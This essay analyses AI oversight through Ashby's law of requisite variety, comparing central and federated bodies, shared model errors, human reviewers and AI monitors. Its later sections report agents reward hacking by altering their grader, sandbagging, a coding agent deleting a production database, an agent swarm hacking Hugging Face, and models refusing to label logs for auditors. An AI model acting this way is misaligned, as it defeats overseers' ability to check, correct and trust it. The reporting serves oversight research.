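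Common rules can also reduce the capacity that division is supposed to add. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety and alignment, in which rules that keep the parts of an organization working towards the same goals usually narrow what each part can do. If common rules allowed the twenty bodies only four of the eight responses, each case would carry at most 2 bits and the total would drop to 2,000 bits. The rules would have the same effect on twenty departments of one body.

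Some problems become harder when several controllers share them. In another of Ashby's examples, a signalman has several trains arriving at once. Any one of them would be easy to handle, but avoiding a collision depends on the pattern of all the trains together. Janssen describes a similar case with AI agents in a financial firm, where one agent is allowed to read confidential papers about a deal and another is allowed to message the trading desk. A breach occurs only if information from the papers reaches the traders, so two overseers who each monitored one agent would see nothing wrong unless they combined their records.

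### Reasons for division from outside the law

Step 5 therefore needs support that the law cannot give. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom also relied on such support. Vincent talked with Ashby at length at Stanford in 1955–56, and he and Elinor later cited the law in defending polycentric government. But they expected several centres to do better largely because people who make their own rules can try different ones and learn which suit local conditions. That could be true of AI oversight even if a central body had all the capacity it needed.

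Federated oversight may also help because separate overseers can make different mistakes. Chin and colleagues argue that societies have been resilient because their many institutions fail for unrelated reasons. They worry that reliance on a few similar AI models will make failures coincide. They discuss this as part of requisite variety, although the formula does not measure how much different controllers' mistakes overlap. The same reasoning could apply to overseers. If a single body does not recognise a type of failure, every deployment it oversees is exposed, whereas one of twenty bodies might notice it. The advantage disappears if all twenty use the same monitoring software and train their staff in the same way.

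A third reason concerns accountability. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, model groups that share a fixed cost and hand their decisions to a self-interested centre. Suppose the cost is 100 a round. In a group of five, everyone pays 20, and if one member leaves, the centre's own share rises to 25. In a group of 50, a departure raises it only from 2 to about 2.04. The centre of a large group therefore has little to lose by exploiting a member who might leave. A group of m members, including the centre, stays accountable only if:

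m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / [d(1 − δ^L)]

Here κ is the shared cost, d is what the centre gains each round by exploiting one member, and α is the probability that the victim finds out and leaves. L is the number of rounds before anyone can leave, and δ is the probability that the game continues after each round. With κ = 100, d = 10, α = 1, δ = 0.9 and L = 1, the right-hand side is 90, so an accountable group can have at most ten members. Thirty members would need at least three centres.

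In simulations with 30 language-model agents, several centres formed repeatedly, but the arrangement was unstable. Agents gathered in large groups, centres exploited them, and the victims left and formed new groups. The mechanism also depends on members being free to leave, and a hospital usually cannot switch to another national AI authority. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that audits and legal sanctions could keep larger groups accountable. Their argument for several centres does not depend on the law of requisite variety, but it has little direct bearing on public authorities that nobody can leave.

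### Whether an oversight body is a controller

The six steps treat the oversight body as Ashby's controller, but there is good reason to object to this, because others do most of the responding. Under the EU AI Act, a hospital or bank that deploys a system must monitor it and suspend it if necessary. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the deployer exercises control and the authority exercises oversight. The authority then resembles the third player in Ashby's table game, who names the target and leaves R to reach it. If so, one small body could set limits for any number of deployments, and its lack of capacity in step 3 would not matter.

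But hospitals and banks are not the perfect controllers that this arrangement needs, so another body has to notice when their controls fail and respond. That body is itself a controller, one level up. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that influences its drivers through constraints and incentives instead of steering the trucks itself. The law applies to such a company and to any oversight body that can detect failures and change what happens next, but not to one that only publishes reports on past failures and has no influence on future ones. Janssen similarly places purely retrospective evaluators outside the good regulator theorem.

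This reply keeps the law relevant but weakens step 1, because the disturbances are now failures of local controls, which should be rarer than the errors of the AI systems themselves. Suppose each of the 1,000 deployers handles its own cases but fails to do so on 2% of days. The central body then faces an average of 20 failures a day and can settle 50, so it no longer needs twenty times the staff, but it must know which deployments are in trouble. This is easy if the deployers report their failures, but if they hide or miss them and the body inspects 50 deployments at random, it will find on average only one of the 20.

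The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, so that more than 50 would almost never occur in one day. If 300 of the deployments use the same model, a single fault in it could defeat all their local controls in one morning. Chin and colleagues describe a similar overload at a company that can answer one freedom-of-information request but not 1,000 at once. The shared fault would overwhelm the central body if each deployment needed its own remedy, but one order might be enough if the provider could withdraw the model everywhere.

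## How varied AI deployments are from an overseer's side

Step 1 of the argument for federated oversight holds that AI deployments present very many situations that need different responses. There are clearly many situations, but two deployments that differ in language, industry, users and purpose add nothing to the variety an overseer faces if the overseer would respond to both in the same way.

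A library might use a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours in Finnish, while a shoe shop uses one to handle returns in English. If both run on the same model, an update could make both invent rules, such as a nonexistent fine or refund deadline. The two chatbots are one case for an overseer, who would restore the previous version and have someone correct the false answers in both.

Suppose a city bank and a rural bank use the same credit model with the same inputs, and at both banks rejections of applicants under 25 double within a month. The city bank has a new application form that no longer passes on how long applicants have held their jobs, and the model treats the blank as zero. The rural bank's form works, but many young farm workers have moved to seasonal contracts, which were rare in the model's training data. The city bank needs to repair its form and the rural bank needs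 a retrained model, and neither fix would help the other bank. The banks are therefore two separate cases, although a catalogue of AI uses would give them almost identical entries.

Since one response can cover several disturbances, the requisite variety is the size of the smallest set of responses that includes a good one for every disturbance. Comparing disturbances in pairs is not enough to find this number. Suppose a restart fixes faults A and B, retraining fixes B and C, and a new data feed fixes A and C. Any two of the faults share a remedy, but no single remedy fixes all three, so the overseer needs two.

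The number also depends on which outcomes are acceptable. Turning a chatbot off ends nearly every failure it can have, so an overseer who accepts that outcome needs only two responses, on and off. The library would lose little, but a hospital that turned off its triage tool would lose whatever help the tool gave its nurses, and a bank that turned off its credit model might have to stop lending. If the service has to continue, the overseer needs more specific remedies. Even an overseer with only an off switch has to know which systems to turn off, which can take up to one bit per deployment. For the 1,000 deployments in the base case, that is up to 1,000 bits a day, and the oversight body can handle 150.

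### Counts of AI uses

The main public counts of AI uses group them by owner, product or task, not by the response a failure would require. They can show how widely AI has spread, but provide only indirect evidence about variety in Ashby's sense.

US federal agencies report their own AI uses to the White House Office of Management and Budget. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The purposes vary widely. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 54% of the Justice Department's uses support law enforcement and 45% of those at the Department of Veterans Affairs support health care. Agencies classed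 445 uses, about 12% of the total, as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome.

The inventory's growth is harder to interpret. OMB's figures show a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings calculates 69%. The difference comes from the 2024 total, which ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts at roughly 2,133. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the overall increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA, whose count rose by about 2,260% to 425.

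OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require agencies to list common commercial products individually in the inventory unless the use is high-impact. Agencies only have to certify that they have such uses, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt even from that. Leaving these products out probably makes federal AI look more varied than it is, because many offices use them in the same way. The inventory also gives an overseer little help in choosing a response. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk-management information.

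The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts AI-enabled medical devices by product rather than by use, so a program that reads scans in 400 hospitals is a single entry on its list. The FDA compiles the list from its own authorization documents, and by 2025 it had more than 1,000 entries, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The list understates the variety an overseer faces if the program fails differently in each hospital, and overstates it if fifty competing programs all fail in the same way.

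The companies that run chatbots can count what people do with them. Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from one week in February 2026 and used software to match them to tasks in O*NET, an American database of occupations. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of use on Claude.ai, its consumer service, down from 24% three months earlier. Among developers who build Claude into their own products, the share of the top ten had grown to 33%. An earlier report in the same series counted over 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations by what they produce into just over 30 categories. Explanations, documents and guidance account for 43% of conversations.

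OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses yet another scheme. It tracks 0.1% of new users and sorts their messages into 53 categories. After six months, these users had tried twice as many kinds of task as at the start. The mix of tasks also differs by country. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), making and analyzing images and other media accounts for 7.8% of messages worldwide, but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The latest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 and covers only accounts that individuals manage. It therefore omits companies' accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where a failure may do more damage than in a private chat.

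Anthropic's two schemes show how much such figures depend on who draws up the categories. If all categories were equally common, 3,000 tasks would have a variety of 11.6 bits and 30 kinds of output would have 4.9. Neither figure measures the variety that an oversight body must match, because an output's category doesn't determine which correction it needs. Two legal letters in the same category may need different corrections, and a false statement in a legal letter may need the same correction as one in a poem, which is in a different category.

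### How a constraint makes control possible

Ashby devotes a late chapter of his book to controllers that face very large systems, such as an ecologist who wants to limit an infection or an economist who wants to prevent a slump. He argues that the difficulty comes from the variety of the disturbances, not from size itself, though variety tends to grow with size but need not. A controller with too little capacity can accept lower standards or acquire more capacity. If neither is possible, it can succeed only if the disturbances are less varied than they look.

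Ashby calls such a regularity a constraint. The three lamps of a British traffic light could be on or off in eight combinations, but a working light shows only four. Someone who treats the lamps as independent will count 3 bits of variety where there are 2. Ashby writes that discovering a constraint may turn "regulation impossible" into "regulation possible". The discovery lowers the estimate of the disturbances' variety but leaves the disturbances unchanged.

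His main example is repetition. Suppose that a thermostatically controlled water bath faces 400 disturbances a year, each of which is a cold draught, sunshine or the immersion of a cold object. They could come in 3^400 different orders, a number with 191 digits, so an engineer could never prepare for each possible year separately. But the bath needs only three rules, one for each kind of disturbance. With three possible responses, there are 27 ways to assign a response to each kind, so choosing the right assignment takes less than 5 bits. Repetition therefore helps whoever writes the rules much more than whoever carries them out, since the bath still has to respond 400 times.

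Disturbances can also be constrained by a common cause, which may reduce the work of responding as well. If 200 organizations use the same model and an update makes it worse, their deployments go wrong together. One decision may then be enough, though an overseer who counts the deployments as independent will expect to need 200.

### Shared models and shared errors

Many organizations rely on the same suppliers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used hiring algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. General-purpose language models are even more widespread, and more than a billion people now use ChatGPT. Deployments could vary even less than the number of suppliers suggests if models from different companies make the same mistakes.

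*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models and mostly answers recorded by public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed, so competition between good models does not guarantee that they will fail in different ways.

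Tests from 2026 found that models also make similar errors in specialised fields. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are typical among human forecasters.

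These results concern what models do when they fail, and provide less evidence about how often they all fail at once. For 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly. All 67 models, from 21 providers, gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models would have been 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong, but the result shows that comparing models two at a time can miss failures common to all of them.

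An oversight body that uses one model to check another might hope to avoid shared errors by choosing a checker from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is:

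p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families. They inferred each model's verdict by applying a simple classifier to its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the rate of shared false acceptance fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Making either model more accurate would usually help more.

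Together, these experiments give good evidence that different models share many errors. They do not show that deployments of those models fail in the same ways, because every model received the same questions in the same form. A bank and a hospital give a model different work, data and powers, and the tests cannot measure how those differences affect its failures.

### The base case with five shared models

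The base case treated the conditions of its 1,000 deployments, at 3 bits each, as independent. Now suppose that the deployments run on five models. If a deployment's condition depends entirely on its model, there are only five independent conditions to deal with:

5 models × 3 bits = 15 bits a day

A body that can handle 150 bits a day has ten times the capacity it needs, provided that one decision about a model takes effect wherever the model is in use. The required capacity falls below 15 bits a day if the five models tend to fail together, and to 3 bits if they always do.

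Suppose instead that 2 of the 3 bits depend on the model and 1 depends on the local setting. One local bit could represent whether the data that a hospital feeds into the tool are complete. The total is then:

(5 models × 2 bits) + (1,000 deployments × 1 bit) = 1,010 bits a day

This is almost seven times the body's capacity. The five models account for 10 bits and the local settings for 1,000. Having 50 models instead of five would raise the total only to 1,100 bits, so the number of models hardly matters once every deployment has a local bit.

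The same calculation shows how small the local part would have to be. If each deployment has x local bits and the other 3 − x depend on its model, the total is:

5 × (3 − x) + 1,000x = 15 + 995x

This stays within 150 bits only if x is at most about 0.136. A local fault that is either present or absent reaches this level when it affects just under 2% of deployments on a given day. Shared models can therefore remove most of the variety in the base case, and the local variety that remains can still be far more than one body of this size can handle.

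### How large the local remainder is

Direct measurements of how much AI deployments vary are scarce, but Bommasani and colleagues come close to one in hiring. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scored job applicants on how they played a set of online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All of these deployments shared the same vendor, method and 12 of the games. The training data differed, because pymetrics built a model for a client from the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job there.

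American regulators look for adverse impact, which usually means that one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group, by a statistically significant margin. The software showed no adverse impact across all applications combined. It recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact, even after a correction for the number of tests. A central body that looked only at the vendor's totals would have missed these cases.

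If these faults were independent, a 10.6% share would amount to about 0.49 bits per position, more than three times the 0.136 bits that the body in the base case could handle. The estimate is rough because it covers one kind of fault at one vendor, and only 40% of applicants stated their race. The models were also designed to be more local than a general-purpose chatbot. Much of this variety is in where the faults are rather than what to do about them. If retraining under a stricter fairness rule would repair every affected model, that one response would be enough, though someone would still have to find out which models need it.

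Averages can also mislead in medicine. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic, which supplies hospital record systems. It gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and chance would give 50%. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap, and results from one hospital can't show how much performance varies across hospitals. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected a much better tool than the one Michigan had.

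Anthropic's June report offers some evidence that the setting affects how much people leave to a general-purpose model's judgment, which it rates from 1 to 5 for each conversation. Among conversations with the same class of model, Sonnet, those in the coding product scored 0.26 points higher than those in the chat and office products. The contrast is clearest for blog posts. People typically went through 13 rounds of exchange to produce one in chat and office sessions, but gave a single instruction in the coding product, which leaves fewer chances to notice a mistake along the way. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But deployments share products as well as models. Five models in three products make 15 combinations, which at 3 bits each would add up to only 45 bits a day, well within one oversight body's capacity.

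Other differences are specific to one organization. When a coding agent wiped PocketOS's production database, the loss depended on what the agent had permission to delete and whether the same command could reach the backups. A company with different permissions and backups could run the same model in the same product without losing data.

How often local conditions change matters as much as how widely they differ. The base case assumes new conditions every day, but a pymetrics model gives the same score for the same game results until someone retrains it. If each position's condition changed only once in 30 days, its 0.49 bits would shrink to about 0.016 bits a day, and a body that could handle 150 bits a day could easily handle 1,000 such positions. A coding agent may meet new files, instructions and permissions several times an hour. A local fault in one out of a hundred of such an agent's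 tasks could produce more variety in a day than a hiring model produces in months.

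## How much one oversight body can know and decide

A coding agent whose files and permissions change several times an hour is hard to follow from a distance. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek used this kind of difficulty to argue against central economic planning. He distinguished scientific knowledge, the general rules that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to hold, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Almost everyone has some knowledge of the second kind that others lack. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and a factory worker knows which machine is idle.

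Hayek held that such knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics. Statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and the right decision may depend on those details. The knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek wrote that economic problems arise only when something changes, so planning would be much easier if plans held good for years. Because circumstances do change, he argued, the people who know them must make the decisions that depend on them.

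If the same is true of AI, one oversight body has too little capacity (step 3 of the argument for federated oversight) for a reason that hiring more staff would not fix. A national body can hire people with general knowledge, such as how models drift. But the city bank and the rural bank whose rejections of young applicants doubled in the same month would report the same figure, and only people on the spot would know that one bank had a faulty form and the other had a new kind of applicant.

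### What an overseer needs to know

An overseer needs to know only what bears on its own decision, not everything that local people know. Hayek's account of prices shows how little that can be. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users use less of it, without needing to know whether a source of supply has failed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Hayek compares these users to an engineer who watches a few dials. An oversight body could work similarly. If a hospital's triage tool misses more urgent cases than the limit allows, the body can order the hospital to reduce the number and let the hospital find the cause.

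This works as long as somebody at the hospital can find the remedy and wants to. If nobody can, the oversight body has to choose a remedy itself, and it needs the details that the monthly figure left out. An error figure is also a poorer signal than a price. The price of tin rises whatever the cause of the shortage, but the error figure rises only if somebody notices the errors and has a category for them. Buyers of tin affect its price by buying, whereas a bank that reports a fault in its credit model knows that the report may lead to an inspection.

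Hayek's argument concerns how far decisions are made from the people who know the facts, not how many authorities make them. Twenty AI authorities, one for each sector, would probably understand their sectors better than a single authority, but none would be in the emergency department. Hayek called a comparable arrangement for the economy, planning by organized industries, a halfway house "which few like when they see it". He also did not want people to decide on local knowledge alone, because they need to know enough about the wider economy to fit their plans to it.

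### Attenuation and amplification

A body with limited capacity can reduce the variety that reaches it (attenuation) or increase the variety of its responses (amplification). Stafford Beer made these the main tools of management cybernetics. As Telukunta and colleagues describe his work, each level of an organization uses both to extend its managers' capacity.

A standard form is a simple attenuator. If every incident report must use one of 16 codes, the code carries at most 4 bits of information, however complicated the incident. Staff can then sort and compare thousands of reports, but the city bank and the rural bank would enter the same code for different faults.

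General rules amplify a central body's decisions by applying each one to many cases. A rule that no coding agent may delete backups, for example, settles all cases of that kind at every company it covers. Such a uniform rule is a passive defence, like a tortoise's shell, and helps only where the same response is right everywhere. A conditional rule can produce different responses in different cases. For example, a central body could require triage tools to refer a patient to a nurse whenever a vital sign is missing. This rule works only because each hospital's software checks for missing values, so the hospitals supply the additional variety.

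Ashby extended the idea to people who, instead of keeping a variable within limits themselves, select and adjust a mechanism that does so. The law of requisite variety does not link the amount of selection this takes to the amount of control the mechanism then provides. In Ashby's water bath example, an engineer chooses the rules once, which takes less than 5 bits of selection, and the mechanism then handles 634 bits of disturbance a year if the three kinds of disturbance are equally common.

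An oversight body that worked like this engineer would judge how well hospitals and banks oversee their own deployments, instead of judging the deployments itself. At 50 reviews a day, it could cover all 1,000 deployments in the base case every 20 working days. That is probably often enough to find a hospital where nobody has the training to override the triage tool, but much too slow to catch a coding agent that received the wrong permissions this morning. The gain also lasts only while disturbances are of the kinds the designer foresaw.

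Telukunta and colleagues propose adjusting an agent's autonomy automatically, using the idea of an "error budget" from software engineering. An error budget is the agreed amount of failure a service may accumulate before engineers stop making risky changes to it. Here the budget covers bad decisions, and an agent loses autonomy as it uses the budget up, so no central body has to rule on individual agents. However, the mechanism needs a prompt measure of decision quality, which a lender lacks when loans take a year to default. Each loss of autonomy also sends more decisions back to people just when things are going wrong.

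### Exception reporting in the base case

Managers often save time by asking to hear only about exceptions. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 deployments have a problem on a given day, and a filter, such as an automatic check on error rates, passes on exactly those. A body that can settle 50 cases can easily handle the ten it receives.

If the filter also flags 10% of the healthy deployments, the result is very different:

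10 problems + (990 healthy deployments × 10%) = 109 cases a day

The body can settle fewer than half of these. If its staff cannot tell a real problem from a false alarm without opening the file, they review an average of between four and five of the ten real problems each day and spend about 45 of their 50 reviews on deployments that were working properly. To keep up, the body needs a filter that flags no more than about 4% of the deployments that are working properly. Even with a perfect filter, the body falls behind once more than 5% of deployments have a problem.

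There is much less variety when problems are rare, and the filter handles most of what remains. The base case required 3,000 bits a day because all eight conditions were equally common. If each deployment instead has an independent 1% chance of a problem, identifying the affected deployments takes about 81 bits a day, and choosing among seven equally likely remedies for ten of them takes another 28. With a perfect filter, the oversight body has to supply only the 28 bits for choosing remedies.

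Filters also miss problems, and a filter that raises fewer false alarms will usually miss more of them. Staff see every false alarm but not the problems the filter misses, so a body that judges its filter by its own workload will be tempted to make it flag too little. A day with few flags may mean that the deployments are healthy or that the filter has failed.

### How well people catch errors

The body's capacity is 150 bits a day only if reviewers settle all 50 cases correctly. If they choose the right one of eight responses only 80% of the time, and their mistakes fall evenly on the other seven, each case carries about 1.7 bits instead of 3, and the capacity drops to 86 bits a day.

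The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers would correct discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The applicants were 528 members of the public. Each had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, a stand-in for job performance. Each had also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300 and decided how much to give back, a stand-in for repaying a bank.

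The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Each professional then chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. The researchers told those who had a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

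The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic advice, so their choice to follow or override a model did not show which kind it was. Their oversight did not prevent the generic models from causing discrimination. A conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reports that they followed advice 55% of the time, when tossing a coin between two applicants would give about 50%, so they were not simply approving whatever the machine suggested. Many overrode good advice to suit their own preferences. The fair models reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

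The payments may have influenced the result. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. The generic models predicted performance with over 91% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the fair ones, so the professionals could earn more by accepting discriminatory advice. Banks and employers create similar incentives, and in interviews participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

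Other experiments also found poor oversight, but the errors differed. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could neither identify nor improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 people screened résumés with biased AI recommendations. According to OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, a vendor's summary of the study, the participants reproduced the AI's racial bias almost perfectly, copying it much more closely than participants did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

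People oversee algorithms better in some tasks than in others. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions operators who took over from autonomous cars in danger, child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, and the many users who notice chatbots' factual errors. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they had received an explanation of the algorithm and used it for several rounds. One likely reason for the difference is that a driver can see the danger on the road, while a recruiter usually has no independent sign that a recommendation is wrong. Walter advises relying on human overseers only where somebody has shown that they prevent harm in that use.

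The Joint Research Centre's participants were judging cases from their own professions, so the study gives little reason to expect better oversight from people closer to the case. A person who sees 12 pairs of applicants would also struggle to notice a pattern of discrimination. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends supplementing individual checks with fairer design, continuous monitoring of outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own record. Somebody has to gather that data from many decisions, but a large bank could do this for itself as well as a ministry could.

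Financial regulators also have doubts about keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what an AI system does. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in February that firms had raised the problem with the Bank of England. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, thought retaining overall accountability was more important. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested exploring automatic limits or kill switches that could halt trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. These are officials'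 judgments, not measurements. Holding managers accountable gives them a reason to build good controls, but a person or system still has to detect the failures.

### Loss of skill

Overseers may become less able to catch errors the longer they work with AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep their skills through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The article cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots had error rates of around 55% even though they had the information they needed to catch the automation's mistakes. These studies are evidence of too much trust in automation, but they do not measure loss of skill, so the size of that effect remains unknown.

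If the argument is right, it also weakens Hayek's case for the person on the spot. A nurse who has followed a triage tool for ten years may still know the patients and the building better than any inspector, but may have become worse at triage. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Hospitals can arrange this for nurses who still treat patients. A central body whose staff have never worked in triage has no triage skills to maintain, so it would have to recruit people from hospitals and replace them as their experience went out of date.

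### AI monitors as added capacity

The best argument for centralized oversight is that human limits matter less if machines can do most of the monitoring. Ashby's law does not require the parts of a controller to be people. A central body that ran AI monitors on all 1,000 deployments could read every log in full and apply the same standard to each. If it found a new fault in one hospital's tool, it could check every other deployment for that fault the same day. Breeden expects central banks to use AI agents in a similar way, to combine many kinds of data and perhaps to simulate how participants in the financial system affect one another.

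AI monitors also partly answer Hayek's argument that knowledge of local circumstances cannot be sent to a central authority as statistics. A language model can read a loan officer's notes, an agent's commands or a nurse's reason for rejecting a recommendation without first sorting them into categories. It might well find the city bank's broken form, but it could not find out what nobody had recorded, such as how ill a patient looked.

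OpenAI has built a system of this kind for its own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. The system covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning (reward-based training) run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that, in an earlier version, less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored, mainly in bespoke or local setups, and people saw only the interactions that looked problematic. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) tested the monitoring from outside the company and found gaps.

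Few central bodies could match this coverage. OpenAI can read what its agents do because they run on its own systems, whereas a national authority would first have to obtain logs from hospitals and banks, many of them full of private information. Coverage also measures only how much is monitored, and a monitor can miss a problem in a transcript it has processed.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how often AI auditors recognise misbehaviour in transcripts of AI agents at work. Human reviewers had already labelled the transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. With the auditors set to flag 5% of innocent transcripts by mistake, the best ones caught nearly all the "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats on a task. Every auditor noticed when one agent altered the function that graded its work so that any answer would pass. The best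 auditors also caught about 80% of the "sandbagging", in which an agent hides what it can do, but catching more would have meant raising more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not seem suitable where an overseer has to catch nearly every instance.

In the base case, an auditor with an 80% catch rate and 5% false alarms would flag eight of the ten problems and about 50 healthy deployments, for a total of 58 cases, slightly more than the body can settle. A second auditor with the same error rates could re-examine the flagged cases. If the two auditors' errors were independent, about six real problems and two or three false alarms would reach the human reviewers. The reviewers would have plenty of time for these, but the auditors would miss nearly four problems a day.

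Two AI auditors are unlikely to make independent errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the figure Gorbett and colleagues found before pairing models from different families, about seven real problems and 19 false alarms would reach the reviewers. The reviewers could still handle them all, but the second auditor would remove far fewer false alarms than it would if their errors were independent.

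METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents, shows how much more a small team can do with AI. According to Hall and Thompson, the agents left 1.2 million file fragments and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR's investigators used AI to analyse this material, which cost roughly $400,000. They also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise the limit on how fast they could use its models, eventually from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. AI let the investigators read more than any group of people could have, but they depended on OpenAI's cooperation to do it.

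AI monitors can also add capacity to federated oversight, since twenty bodies could each rent the same models. But a single body would pay only once to develop and test its monitors, and could compare logs from different sectors without asking permission.

### Who checks the monitors

If machines do the reading, people still have to decide what counts as misbehaviour and how many false alarms to accept to catch one more real problem. A central committee could settle these questions in a few decisions a year, but it would need advice from people who know the deployments, because a missed problem does much more harm in triage than in a shoe shop's chatbot. People also have to settle the cases the machines refer to them. These are likely to be harder than average, so 50 a day may be too optimistic, and new reviewers would have few easy cases to learn from.

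The monitors need checking too. METR's investigators warned that their AI analysts might have made undetected errors. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators also said that their method would not have been robust against deceptive analysts. Hall and Thompson had wanted to test two more models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models judge other models from the same company more leniently.

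One way to check a monitor is to have people read a random sample of what it did not flag. In the base case with one auditor, two real problems a day remain among about 940 unflagged deployments. If reviewers spent all day, every day reading 50 of these, they would find a missed problem about once every nine days and have no time for the flagged cases. At that rate, they would need two months or more to distinguish an auditor that misses 20% of problems from one that misses 40%.

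Tests with known faults are much faster. OpenAI runs its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has testers try to defeat the system. Fifty planted faults would give a usable estimate of the miss rate within a day, though only for the kinds of fault the testers had thought of. People also label these tests, so if the human reviewers have overlooked a kind of misbehaviour, an auditor that overlooks it too will still score well.

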